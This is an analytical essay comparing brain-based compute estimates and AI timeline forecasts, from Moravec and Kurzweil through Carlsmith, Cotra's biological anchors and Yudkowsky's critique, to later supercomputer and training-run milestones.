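Between the last two rows, the computing requirement rose tenfold and the price of the machine fell tenfold, so a dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing. At the old rate of progress, a hundredfold per decade, this would have pushed the predicted date back ten years. The date hardly moved, because data from the 1990s showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than Moravec had assumed.

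The much larger slip came earlier, when the date moved from 1984 to about 2030. Moravec did not work out how much of this was due to the computing requirement, but his figures allow a rough calculation. If "a few billion" means $3 billion, the 1974 forecast needed about 330 operations per second per dollar, while the 1998 forecast needed 10^11. Hardware improving a hundredfold per decade would take about 42 years to close this gap of 8.5 orders of magnitude.

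| Change | Orders of magnitude | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement, from 10^12 to 10^14 | 2 | 10 |
| Budget, from $3 billion to $1,000 | 6.5 | 32 |
| Total | 8.5 | 42 |

By this calculation, the brain estimate accounts for ten years of the slip and the disappearance of the Apollo-scale project for 32. The actual slip was 46 years, which is close to that total given how rough the inputs are.

The 1976 paper leads to a different breakdown of the slip. In that year $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by 1986. From that forecast, the slip to 2030 is 44 years. The rising requirement again accounts for ten of those years and the smaller budget for fifteen. The remaining 19 come from hardware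 costing much more than he forecast. By his later account, a 1 MIPS workstation still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s, whereas the 1976 forecast implied a price of about one dollar. Some of this gap arises because a workstation is a complete product, while the 1976 price was for parts bought in bulk. Whichever starting point is right, the rising requirement accounts for less than a quarter of the slip.

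Moravec had good evidence for assuming a smaller hardware budget. AI researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Their budgets fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so their programs stayed at 1 MIPS for thirty years. He also argued in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less.

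Still, the smaller budget changed what the date meant. In 1974 Moravec forecast when a determined government could build the first machine with enough power, but by 1998 he was forecasting when such machines would be cheap enough to sell. According to the 1998 paper, the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade. A forecaster who thought somebody would pay for one could have used the same brain estimate to predict sufficient hardware by 2008.

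### Kurzweil's estimates

Ray Kurzweil's early estimate was higher. In a talk that the online magazine Edge published as *The Singularity*, he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing within about twenty years. He described a hundred trillion connections all computing at once, which implies about 200 calculations per second for each. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used the rounder figure of 10^16.

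Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate. His 2024 book puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, according to the review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). That is a hundredth of his 2005 figure and the same as Moravec's. In the Science Friday interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said "about a trillion", or 10^12. That may have been a slip of the tongue, and the book is the better guide to his considered view.

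His dates did not move. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps to 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which an AI has to be indistinguishable from a person in a text conversation. He first gave that date in 1999. But a hundredfold cut in the requirement ought to matter. In the interview he said that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, so $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10^14. That already exceeds the new requirement. To reach the old one at his rate of one doubling every sixteen months would take another eight years or so, until about 2031. (The latest points on his price chart are for Google chips that customers can only rent, which makes their price per dollar partly a matter of judgement.)

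Hardware progress did not slow down to offset the cut in Kurzweil's brain estimate. He reports that computing per dollar rose about 11,200-fold between the two books, which fits the doubling time he uses. The simplest explanation is that he does not recalculate the 2029 date from each new brain estimate, but uses the hardware trend to support a prediction he had already made. He told his interviewer that the predicted event would probably come sooner.

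Kurzweil's other date, 2045, is for the merging of human and machine intelligence that he calls the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasting, traces this date to the amount of machine computation that would greatly disrupt society, so a lower estimate for one brain need not change it. The review also reports Kurzweil saying that if 10^14 turns out to be too little for a brain, there will soon be enough computing to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. He could therefore accept a very large increase in the requirement and still predict only a short delay.

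### Emulating a brain

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each neuron. He acknowledged that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people might learn how to replace groups of neurons with something simpler only after they had built a whole artificial brain by modelling each neuron. In that case the first human-level machine would need much more computing than Moravec estimated.

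Ten years later, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain, which means copying its workings in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. The roadmap also estimated when $1 million would buy the necessary hardware, with separate estimates based on trends in ordinary computers and in supercomputers.

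| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemistry of the cell (the metabolome) | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

The estimates rise by eleven orders of magnitude in ten years, from Moravec's 10^14 in 1998 through Kurzweil's 10^16 in 2005 to the top of this range in 2008, mostly because the target changed to emulation. The builders of an emulation can copy parts whose purpose they don't know, but since they can't tell which details matter, they have to include more of them, and this takes much more computing. We can infer little from the figures about the requirement for a human-level AI that people design or train.

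### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He used four methods, which he also describes in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

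Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. He thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He budgets separately for computing when each neuron fires, and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons gives the same range. He expects learning and the brain's other forms of signalling to fit within that range, though learning is a large uncertainty.

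Carlsmith's calculation is close to Kurzweil's older one and differs mainly in the rate. Kurzweil assumes 200 calculations per second at each connection, which is at least 200 times Carlsmith's firing rate. With Kurzweil's 10^14 connections, one firing per second and one FLOP per signal, the estimate is 10^14 FLOP per second, compared with 2 × 10^16 calculations per second at Kurzweil's rate. Changing the assumed rate can therefore move the estimate by two orders of magnitude without the discovery of any new component of the mind.

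Carlsmith applied Moravec's functional method to newer evidence. He objects that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith also found that reasonable ways of scaling from retina to brain, by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, give factors from 10^3 to 10^6. Moravec's retina figure then implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, a range that includes all three of his published estimates. The neural network estimates imply 10^16 to 10^20.

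The retina evidence is the best evidence for upward drift within a single method, and it is what one would expect if earlier forecasters had left components out. But Carlsmith treats it as weak evidence. The networks may use far more computing than the job requires, since their designers wanted to predict nerve signals accurately and had no need to limit computing. He is also unsure how the computing required would grow for a full retina.

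He tried the same method on the visual cortex, which processes visual input. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that a person can recognise. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to fully match a person. His guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

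The limit method derives an upper bound from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. An ordinary computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOP, so this isn't a strict limit on the requirement. But several of the experts were confident that the true figure is much lower, and Carlsmith found their arguments plausible.

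The communication method compares how fast information moves within brains and computers. Carlsmith cites two estimates that use this method, but he did not vet them. The first, a loose comparison with a $10,000 graphics chip, suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The second, from AI Impacts, compares the brain with supercomputers and gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He was estimating how much computing would be enough, not the minimum needed, and compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a new one but not the fewest that would work. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low requirements.

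### Comparing like with like

Putting the estimates in order of date shows how much the apparent trend depends on which ones a reader includes.

| Year | Forecaster | Goal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | Match the brain's abilities | 10^12 |
| 1988 | Moravec | Match the brain's abilities | 10^13 |
| 1998 | Moravec | Match the brain's abilities | 10^14 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Match the brain's abilities | 10^16 |
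| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulate a brain | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Match the brain's abilities | 10^15 probably enough |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Match the brain's abilities | 10^14 |

The figures rise continuously up to 2008. Without the one row that has a different goal, they rise until 2005 and then fall. Another estimate from the later period is also low. The engineer Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded, as quoted by AI Impacts, that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic capacity.

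Forecasters who revisited their own figures are more informative, because their goals stayed roughly the same. Moravec raised his estimate by a factor of a hundred, Kurzweil lowered his by the same factor, and McCarthy left his unchanged. Three people are too few to establish a general tendency. Moravec's estimate rose by an average of 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, while computing per dollar was growing by 0.2 or more. By the formula for predicted dates, a requirement rising at Moravec's rate delays the date by about five months for every year that passes. For Platt's law to hold, the requirement would have to rise more than twice as fast.

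Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to run a human-level mind is three orders of magnitude higher than Moravec's first estimate, made 46 years earlier, but Carlsmith's own range spans four orders of magnitude. These estimates have therefore drifted upward slightly at most, and they have shown no steady direction since 1998. They can't explain why Cotra's training requirement is so large, because her estimate for running the system was about the same as the one Kurzweil gave fifteen years earlier.

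## The move from running a mind to training one

Estimates rose most when forecasters switched from the computing needed to run a human-level mind to the computing needed to produce one. A brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty-odd years, and a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need about that much training, so this figure provides a way to compare the two. Cotra's 2020 report gave three-quarters of its weight to estimates of training compute with medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

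### Parameters, examples and horizons

Cotra assumed that people would build a transformative model the way they built neural networks in 2020. A neural network contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which training corrects slightly after each batch of examples. The total computing is a product of three quantities:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the amount of computing the model does in a subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether an adjustment made the model better or worse. *N* is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires.

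For *F*, Cotra used 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *N* depends on the number of parameters, so she estimated that first. In most networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations each time the network runs. She thought a model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep pace with a person, since people speak two or three words a second and the fastest react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model working at 10^16 FLOP/s would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

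Larger models need more examples. Cotra's central assumption was that *N* grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the examples by about 1.7. Her published medians imply an *N* of about 10^14. (The constant in one of her worked examples would give six times as many. She combined whole probability distributions, so her medians don't exactly match a product of central values.)

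This makes the training estimate very sensitive to the brain estimate. A model that does ten times as much computing per second also has ten times as many parameters and needs about six times as many examples, so its training takes about sixty times as much computing. Carlsmith's main range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, which becomes more than seven orders in the training requirement.

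*H* was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model that answers customer service calls has a horizon of at most a few minutes, the length of a call. Cotra expected models with horizons this short to automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work. But she thought a single model that transformed the economy would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training methods are less efficient than that, so researchers might have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution did this for animals, and it took a generation, often months or years, to show whether one animal's brain was better than another's. The horizon for training a good learner might be just as long.

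She also gave several reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can rate a model's actions long before the consequences arrive, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, because it was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy.

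A real model would learn some skills over seconds and others over years, so *H* is an average. In one simple scheme, a fixed fraction of the examples goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. A model with the longer average needs about 150,000 times as much training, and Cotra remained very uncertain which average was closer to the truth.

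She divided the range from one second to a billion seconds into three equal parts on a log scale. The middle part has a median of about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or nearly nine hours, which gives

10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

*H* times *N* is 3 × 10^18 seconds, or about a hundred billion years of experience. The total training compute is 10.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^24 FLOP of a human childhood. One of those orders comes from the model doing more computing per second than a brain, and the other 9.5 come from the model needing more experience than a child.

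### The six anchors

Three of Cotra's six anchors come from the three horizon ranges. The others are the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor, and one based on the size of the human genome. She weights each anchor by her probability that it best describes the smallest amount of training that would work with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
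| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
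| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary of *Biological Anchors* swaps the short- and long-horizon weights and gives medians for both anchors that differ from Cotra's by a factor of ten. If each anchor's whole weight were placed at its median, the weighted median would be the medium-horizon anchor's, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about thirty times the 10^33 given in the report.

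The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through short genomes that produce large brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a model with that many parameters would need far fewer examples than one with 3 × 10^14. Cotra doubted that anybody could design such a model soon, and she had some evidence against the idea. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If genome length determined how much training a model needs, researchers could have trained a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person for a little over $2 million, but they had tried similar things without success.

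For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^16 seconds had passed since the first neurons, with an average population of 10^21 tiny animals, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10^4 FLOP/s. This gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. She thought researchers could do better, because natural populations are larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy measure of intelligence. Training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took less computing than one second of evolution in this estimate, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

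Even so, Cotra left the evolution anchor at its full value, partly to allow for costs she might have missed, and called this "an easy fudge". She had also raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold. Both choices raised the estimate, but neither has much effect on the median. Lowering both anchors a thousandfold would leave the median at 3 × 10^34. The horizon matters far more. If she had put all her neural-network weight on short horizons, the median would have dropped to 10^31.

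### What the jump did to the predicted date

Cotra used a price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar for an efficient project in 2020. At that price, a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $3 × 10^17, thousands of times the world's yearly output. She expected three trends to make it affordable. In Epoch AI's summary, the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and spending on one training run could rise to 1% of the output of the largest national economy.

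If better algorithms also halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, the cost falls about a millionfold by 2045, to $290 billion. The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows by 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2045 will be about $440 billion, so the run becomes affordable shortly before then. Cotra's median was a few years later, partly because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was above the evolution anchor.

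The date is close to Moravec's, even though the requirements look so different. In 1998 Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2030, when a $1,000 computer would perform 10^14 operations a second. Over three years of use, such a computer would perform about 10^22 operations, or 10^19 per dollar.

| | Moravec, 1998 | Cotra, 2020 (medium horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing required | 10^22 over three years | 3 × 10^34 with 2020 algorithms |
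| Reduction from better algorithms by 2045 | None assumed | About 1,000-fold |
| Budget | $1,000 | $440 billion |
| Computing needed per dollar | 10^19 | 7 × 10^19 |

The requirement rises by 12.5 orders of magnitude between the two columns. The larger budget offsets 8.6 of them and better algorithms offset three, so each dollar has to buy only seven times as much computing. At Cotra's rate of hardware progress, that takes about seven years. Moravec's machine would arrive only in about 2037 at the same rate, so roughly half of the delay from 2030 to the mid-2040s comes from a less optimistic view of hardware prices rather than from training.

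Cotra's larger budget made sense because a company pays for training only once and can then run many copies of the model. It can therefore justify spending far more on a training run than on a machine that does one person's work. But the dates alone don't show that the requirement changed so much.

### Later estimates on the same scale

Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model used a requirement of about 10^36 FLOP, about thirty times the middle of Cotra's range. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms, so they are directly comparable. But Davidson was forecasting full automation of the work people do, a more demanding target than the model Cotra was forecasting, which would transform the economy. The harder target could account for the whole increase.

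Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, relies on scaling laws instead of biology. These laws are measured relationships between the computing used to train a language model and how well the model predicts text. The approach uses them to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model whose writing is indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a demanding task, such as a scientific paper. This estimate is meant as an upper bound, because a model might do the work well without imitating a person perfectly. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, treats the requirement for full automation as an input that users can change, and measures it in effective compute.

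Anyone comparing these figures has to check which year's algorithms they assume. Davidson's 10^36 assumes the algorithms of 2020. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, the equivalent figure for 2026 is between 10^35 and 3 × 10^35. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain every year, it is 10^30. Two forecasters who agree about how hard human-level AI is to build could therefore publish figures six orders of magnitude apart because one assumes 2020 algorithms and the other assumes 2026 algorithms.

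### Yudkowsky's critique

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is the best-known attack on this way of forecasting. Yudkowsky wrote it as a dialogue with a series of forecasters, each of whom believes that the one before picked the wrong biological quantity and that the problem is now fixed. Moravec counts the computing needed to run a brain. Around 2006, an anonymous person on the internet objects that Moravec left out the computing needed to produce one, adds up the computing done by all the brains in evolutionary history, and gets about 10^43 operations. In 2020, Open Philanthropy replaces evolution with gradient descent.

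Yudkowsky thinks they all share the deeper mistake of assuming that AI will use computing roughly as biology does. He compares this to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. He thinks that if we knew as much about how they use computing, we would dismiss the computing comparison too.

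The analogy shows that equal use of a resource doesn't imply equal ability. But computing is a much better guide than electricity to what an AI system can do. By 2020, researchers had found that larger training runs improved neural networks predictably, and no similar law connects a computer's power consumption to its intelligence. Someone could reject every biological anchor and still have good reason to base forecasts on computing, as the Direct Approach does.

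Yudkowsky's argument about the direction of the error is stronger. He says the 2006 evolution estimate was bound to be too high because re-running evolution is what people would do if they had no idea how to design a mind. Nobody could have been sure then that gradient descent would need less compute, but it was a safe bet that some method would. The same reasoning applies to Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to reach human-level AI with the methods known in 2020.

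Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought her rate of improvement was far too slow. If it had held in the past, methods from before 2017 should have matched the language model GPT-2 with only about twice its computing, and the methods of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He found both implausible, since researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers, which widens with scale, supports him on language models, because it shows a gain from replacing a method that a rate based on refining one method would miss.

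His history also explains why Moravec left out training. In the 1980s, people wrote chess programs and ran them without a huge training phase. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because its makers had no standard way to get better results by putting that much computing into a single model.

The claim that these forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away has less support, since only one of the four, Cotra's median, matches exactly. The evolution estimate, as Yudkowsky tells it, came with no date, only the claim that AI was not "coming any time soon". Moravec and Kurzweil looked ahead 22 years, although commenters on the essay point to a passage in Moravec's 1988 book that puts human-level machines forty years away.

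The training estimates do not drift upward either. The only two figures in Yudkowsky's account for the computation needed to produce a mind are the 2006 evolution estimate of about 10^43 operations and the middle of Cotra's distribution, 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The later figure is more than eight orders of magnitude lower. The upward jump appears only when estimates of running a mind are followed by estimates of training one.

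Yudkowsky predicted that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with getting this right and finds that most of her assumptions have held up better than her challengers'. It also finds her forecast date in the 2050s no longer plausible, so Yudkowsky was right that it was too late.

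### Bounding the date

Near the end of the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky can't say that Cotra's figure is predictably too high while also denying that it is an upper bound because her method might not work at all. Yudkowsky accepts some of this and separates his two claims. He says that the biological estimate provides very little information, and that his own view of AI suggests the date is too late.

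Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defends the biological anchors method as a way to set bounds on AI timelines. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method very useful. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that most of Yudkowsky's objections concern assumptions that the report explicitly doesn't make about how people will develop AI.

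Treating evolution's computing as an upper bound avoids the problem with the 20-watt comparison. It assumes only that people with that much computing, suitable data and training environments could find some way to build human-level AI, whether or not it resembles evolution. Cotra gave this a 90% chance, even with 2020 algorithms, and gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount of computing or less would be enough. She considered requirements below 10^23 FLOP extremely unlikely.

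Those limits are 18 orders of magnitude apart. When computing grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that range would have taken ninety years, so the limits were almost useless to Moravec for predicting a date. At the 1.7 orders a year that Epoch AI now estimates for effective compute, it would take less than eleven years, though spending would reach its limit if growth continued that long. The limits have become informative because compute grows faster, not because of new knowledge about biology.

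However, Karnofsky's defence doesn't cover the figure most people remember, Cotra's median of 2050. Where that median falls within her published range depends heavily on her horizon lengths and weights.

### Would the method have given 2050 in earlier years?

The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue offers another possible defence, saying the report tries to show that the same method "would also have pointed to around 2050" if used in earlier years. If true, this would count against Platt's law, because the predicted date would have stayed the same while the wait got shorter. But the speaker is fictional, and Cotra's derivation of the training requirement contains no such test.

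Suppose someone in 2000 had used Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and growth rates. Going back twenty years makes hardware 256 times as expensive and the requirement 256 times as large, so the training run costs about $2 × 10^22. At the same rates, the cost then falls to 1% of American output in about 2045, as before. This is not evidence for the method. The calculation reverses the growth rates and then reapplies them, so it would reproduce the original forecast whatever requirement Cotra had chosen.

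A forecaster in 2000 would have used the trends of the time, such as Moravec's recent finding that computing power was doubling every year. Applying that rate to hardware prices and changing nothing else makes the training run affordable in about 2026. The forecaster would also have had to guess how many examples a large network needs, since researchers had not yet run the scaling experiments that Cotra relied on. A forecaster in 2000 could have used this method to arrive at 2050 only with information from 2020.

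### Did Moravec ignore training?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character says that Moravec's estimate was bound to be far too low because it left out training. A commenter on the essay replies that Moravec did expect developing AI to take much more computing than a single human lifetime. According to the commenter, Moravec thought human-level AI would arrive around the time brain-scale computers became cheap enough for researchers to use freely.

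That fits Moravec's 1998 forecast, since researchers could buy many machines at $1,000 each. A million machines running at 10^14 operations a second for ten years would perform about 3 × 10^28 operations, which happens to be close to the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. One childhood at the same rate takes only 10^23. Moravec never published a training estimate like this, but his forecast left room for a good deal of training and experiment.

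### Correction, change of subject or goalpost-shifting

Including the compute needed for training corrected the forecast. By 2020 the leading AI systems all depended on large training runs, so a computer as fast as a brain was clearly not enough to produce one. Cotra had this evidence whether or not any predicted date had been missed. She also stated openly what she was estimating and showed how she reached her estimate, which a forecaster quietly changing a failed forecast would not do.

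Estimates of the compute needed to run a mind hardly changed during this shift, as we should expect if earlier forecasters had measured the wrong quantity. A chart running from Moravec's 10^14 to Cotra's 3 × 10^34 therefore switches partway from the compute needed to run a mind to the compute needed to train one, so its slope can't show how fast the requirement was rising.

The need for a correction is much more certain than its size. Extra experience accounts for 9.5 orders of magnitude, but that figure depends on a horizon length that Cotra could only guess. Her medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. A forecaster who used her framework with a different horizon could arrive at a requirement a thousand times lower.

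## What happened when hardware passed the estimates

By the end of 2011, the fastest supercomputer had passed all of Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power and Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10^16 operations per second, but human-level AI had not arrived. About ten years later, training runs passed the amount of computing a brain does in a childhood. By then AI was improving so quickly that several forecasters lowered their estimates of what human-level AI would require.

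### When computers became as fast as the estimates

The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by timing them on a large problem in linear algebra. Japan's Earth Simulator took first place in June 2002 at 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, which exceeded the 10^13 Moravec had used in the 1980s. ASCI White, the machine it displaced, had a theoretical peak above 10^13 but reached 7.2 × 10^12 on the test, according to TOP500's *November 2002* (2002), so the date hardware passed Moravec's figure depends on whether one counts theoretical peak or measured speed. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 in 2005. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 in TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in TOP500's *November 2011* (2011).

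Cheap computers took much longer to reach the estimates. The last column below uses Kurzweil's figure of about 1.35 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and his doubling time of sixteen months.

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Fastest supercomputer | $1,000 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, mid-1980s | June 2002 | about 2018 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | 2005 | about 2022 |
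| 10^15 | Carlsmith, 2020 | June 2008 | about 2027, if the trend holds |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005; Cotra, 2020 | November 2011 | about 2031, if the trend holds |

In 2002 computers could play chess as well as the world champion. In 2005 driverless cars finished a desert race for the first time, and in 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Each of these systems did one kind of task.

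The dates when supercomputers passed the estimates rule out very little, because hardly anybody used these machines to attempt AI. The Earth Simulator modelled the climate, while BlueGene/L and Roadrunner belonged to American weapons laboratories. A program called AlexNet set off the current AI boom in 2012 by recognising objects in photographs much better than its rivals. Its makers trained it on two gaming graphics cards with a combined speed of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a three-thousandth of the K computer's.

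Forecasters also didn't raise their estimates of the brain's computing power to keep them above the speed of new supercomputers. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate was 10^15 FLOP/s, which Roadrunner had reached twelve years earlier. To exceed the K computer's speed, his estimate would have had to be above 10^16 FLOP/s.

The largest machines have since passed the lowest emulation estimate too. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranks China's LineShine first at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It is the fifth machine to exceed 10^18 FLOP/s, the 2008 estimate for a brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons. Nobody has a complete map of a human brain's connections, so nobody can yet test whether that much computing is enough.

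The dates for cheap computing fit the history of AI better. Moravec said in 1998 that human-level AI would come when computers capable of 10^14 operations per second were cheap. A thousand dollars bought that much computing power in about 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The match is partly luck, since AI companies train their models on thousands of chips at once. Still, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) judge in *AI Futures Model* that the early brain-based forecasts have held up well compared with what most people at the time would have predicted.

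### When training passed a human childhood

Cotra's unadjusted estimate of the computing a brain does while growing up is 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By April 2022, Google's language model PaLM had passed Cotra's estimate, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That total follows from its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. PaLM could explain jokes and solve school arithmetic problems. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about ten times as much computing as PaLM and could write short working programs. The largest known training run as of late 2026 is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI lists at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times Cotra's estimate.

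These runs are much better evidence than the supercomputers, because companies were trying to build the most capable AI they could afford. Cotra stated her requirements for 2020 algorithms, so runs that used better algorithms were equivalent to more FLOP than they actually used. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly ten times the median of her lifetime anchor. If they improved tenfold a year, it was equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, which also exceeds the median of her short-horizon anchor.

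Cotra's reasoning about AlphaStar implies that these runs should remove much of the probability from her lowest anchors, which would raise the overall estimate. The estimates instead fell because forecasters were more impressed by what the new models could do.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra updated her forecast, moving her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised the probability she gave to its arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 to 60%. Hadshar summarises the update in a comparison of Cotra's model with the 2022 forecasting tournament.

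Her main reason was a lower bar. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most research and engineering in machine learning, because that would soon produce AI that could do the rest. Suppose people would need ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist. If AI made their research ten times faster, they would need only one. (This lowers the requirement by changing the target, so it is a different kind of revision from finding that the old target needs less computing.)

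A narrower job needs a smaller model, and Cotra thought machine-learning research would also suit training with quick feedback. She had originally expected long horizons because she thought transformative models would need a humanlike skill at learning. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that researchers could train that skill with little compute, but she now thought the first transformative models could do without it. She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor.

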